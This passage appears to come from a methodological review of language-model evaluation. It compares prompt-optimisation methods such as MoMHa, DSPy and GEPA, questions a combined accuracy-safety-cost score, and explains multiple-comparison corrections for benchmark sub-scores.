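Mukherjee and Tanjim suggest that the summaries left out which call had caused a failure, while the full records let the agent find and fix it.

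A broader comparison gives much weaker support for full records. Averaged over 17 kinds of task and up to 12 models, accuracy was 64.1% with full records and 63.9% with scores alone. Full records did better on ten kinds of task and worse on seven. On text classification, they led by two points instead of 16. The paper also credits full records with safer behavior, but most of that gain came from one of the three safety tests, and scores alone did slightly better on the other two. Full records may help on particular tasks, but this comparison provides little evidence of a general advantage.

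The main results also depend on a formula that combines several goals:

$$J=\frac{\text{accuracy}\times\text{safety}}{\ln(\text{tokens})}$$

The main comparison covers seven kinds of capability task written for the study and three kinds of safety task taken from an existing benchmark. MoMHa scored 0.482 overall, and the prompt-building system DSPy scored 0.363. The scoring multiplies every result, including those for programming, by the average score on the three safety tests. On the seven capability tasks, DSPy was slightly more accurate (54.2% against 53.9%), but it used 2,229 tokens per example, compared with 672 for MoMHa. A user with a limited budget might therefore prefer MoMHa, but one who cares only about accuracy would have little reason to.

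GEPA, a 2025 method in Mukherjee and Tanjim's comparison, uses written feedback to improve prompts. A language model reads records of earlier attempts, considers what went wrong and rewrites the instructions. GEPA also keeps prompts that do best on particular examples, even if their average is lower, so it needs a separate score for each example. Like GEPA, MIPROv2 rewrites only the instructions, but it chooses among candidates by their scores. GEPA led MIPROv2 by 0.381 to 0.350 on the ten kinds of task in the main comparison, but only by 0.304 to 0.301 on seven public capability benchmarks. These figures don't isolate the effect of written feedback, because they come from the same combined formula and the two methods search in different ways.

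### The cost of many sub-scores

IFEval has 25 kinds of instruction. Suppose a developer tests a change that has no effect on any of them and calls a difference real if it would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. If the 25 tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is:

$$1-0.95^{25}\approx 72\%$$

Sub-scores from the same answers are usually related, which tends to lower this figure but doesn't remove the risk. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.2%. This keeps the chance of any false finding to at most 5%, whether or not the tests are related.

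Balunović and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons when they checked whether models had memorized MathConstruct's problems. They reworded the problems and compared the scores of 12 models on both versions. One model's scores, those of o1-mini, differed by 4.0 points, with a margin of error of 3.6. This difference would be statistically significant in a single test, but it didn't pass the stricter threshold for 12 tests.

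The same correction changes which of GraphInstruct's findings look reliable. For each of the 18 effects in the table at the start of this section, Wei and colleagues counted how many of the 11 models gained or lost more than 0.005. A sign test calculates how often a count at least this uneven would occur if gains and losses were equally likely. Five of the 18 effects pass at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one. Only the gain from solved examples on domain tasks also passes the Bonferroni threshold. The loss from solved examples where several constraints combine isn't close to either threshold, with six models losing and three gaining. The sign test ignores the size of the changes, so the large losses of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini could still be real.

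The cutoff of 0.005 is also too low for some levels. The team based it on how much GPT-4o-mini's overall score varied once extra repair rounds had stopped helping. The editing level has only 50 prompts, and the team estimates its margin of error at 0.019.

Having so many scores also makes it easy to accidentally compare different kinds of score. Wei and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 beat the newer GPT-4.1 on numerical properties, by 0.808 to 0.759, but the first figure is GPT-3.5's score with its best prompting strategy and the second is GPT-4.1's average over all four strategies. GPT-4.1 is ahead whether the comparison uses each model's best strategy (0.819 to 0.808) or its average (0.758 to 0.751).

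Stricter thresholds make real effects harder to detect. With 25 tests, a benchmark needs about twice as many prompts as with one test to keep an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size. A more efficient approach is to use the sub-scores from one set of prompts to choose one or two questions, then test only those on new prompts. The correction then has to cover only those questions. This is easiest for benchmarks that generate their prompts automatically, such as Vasileva's CSE.
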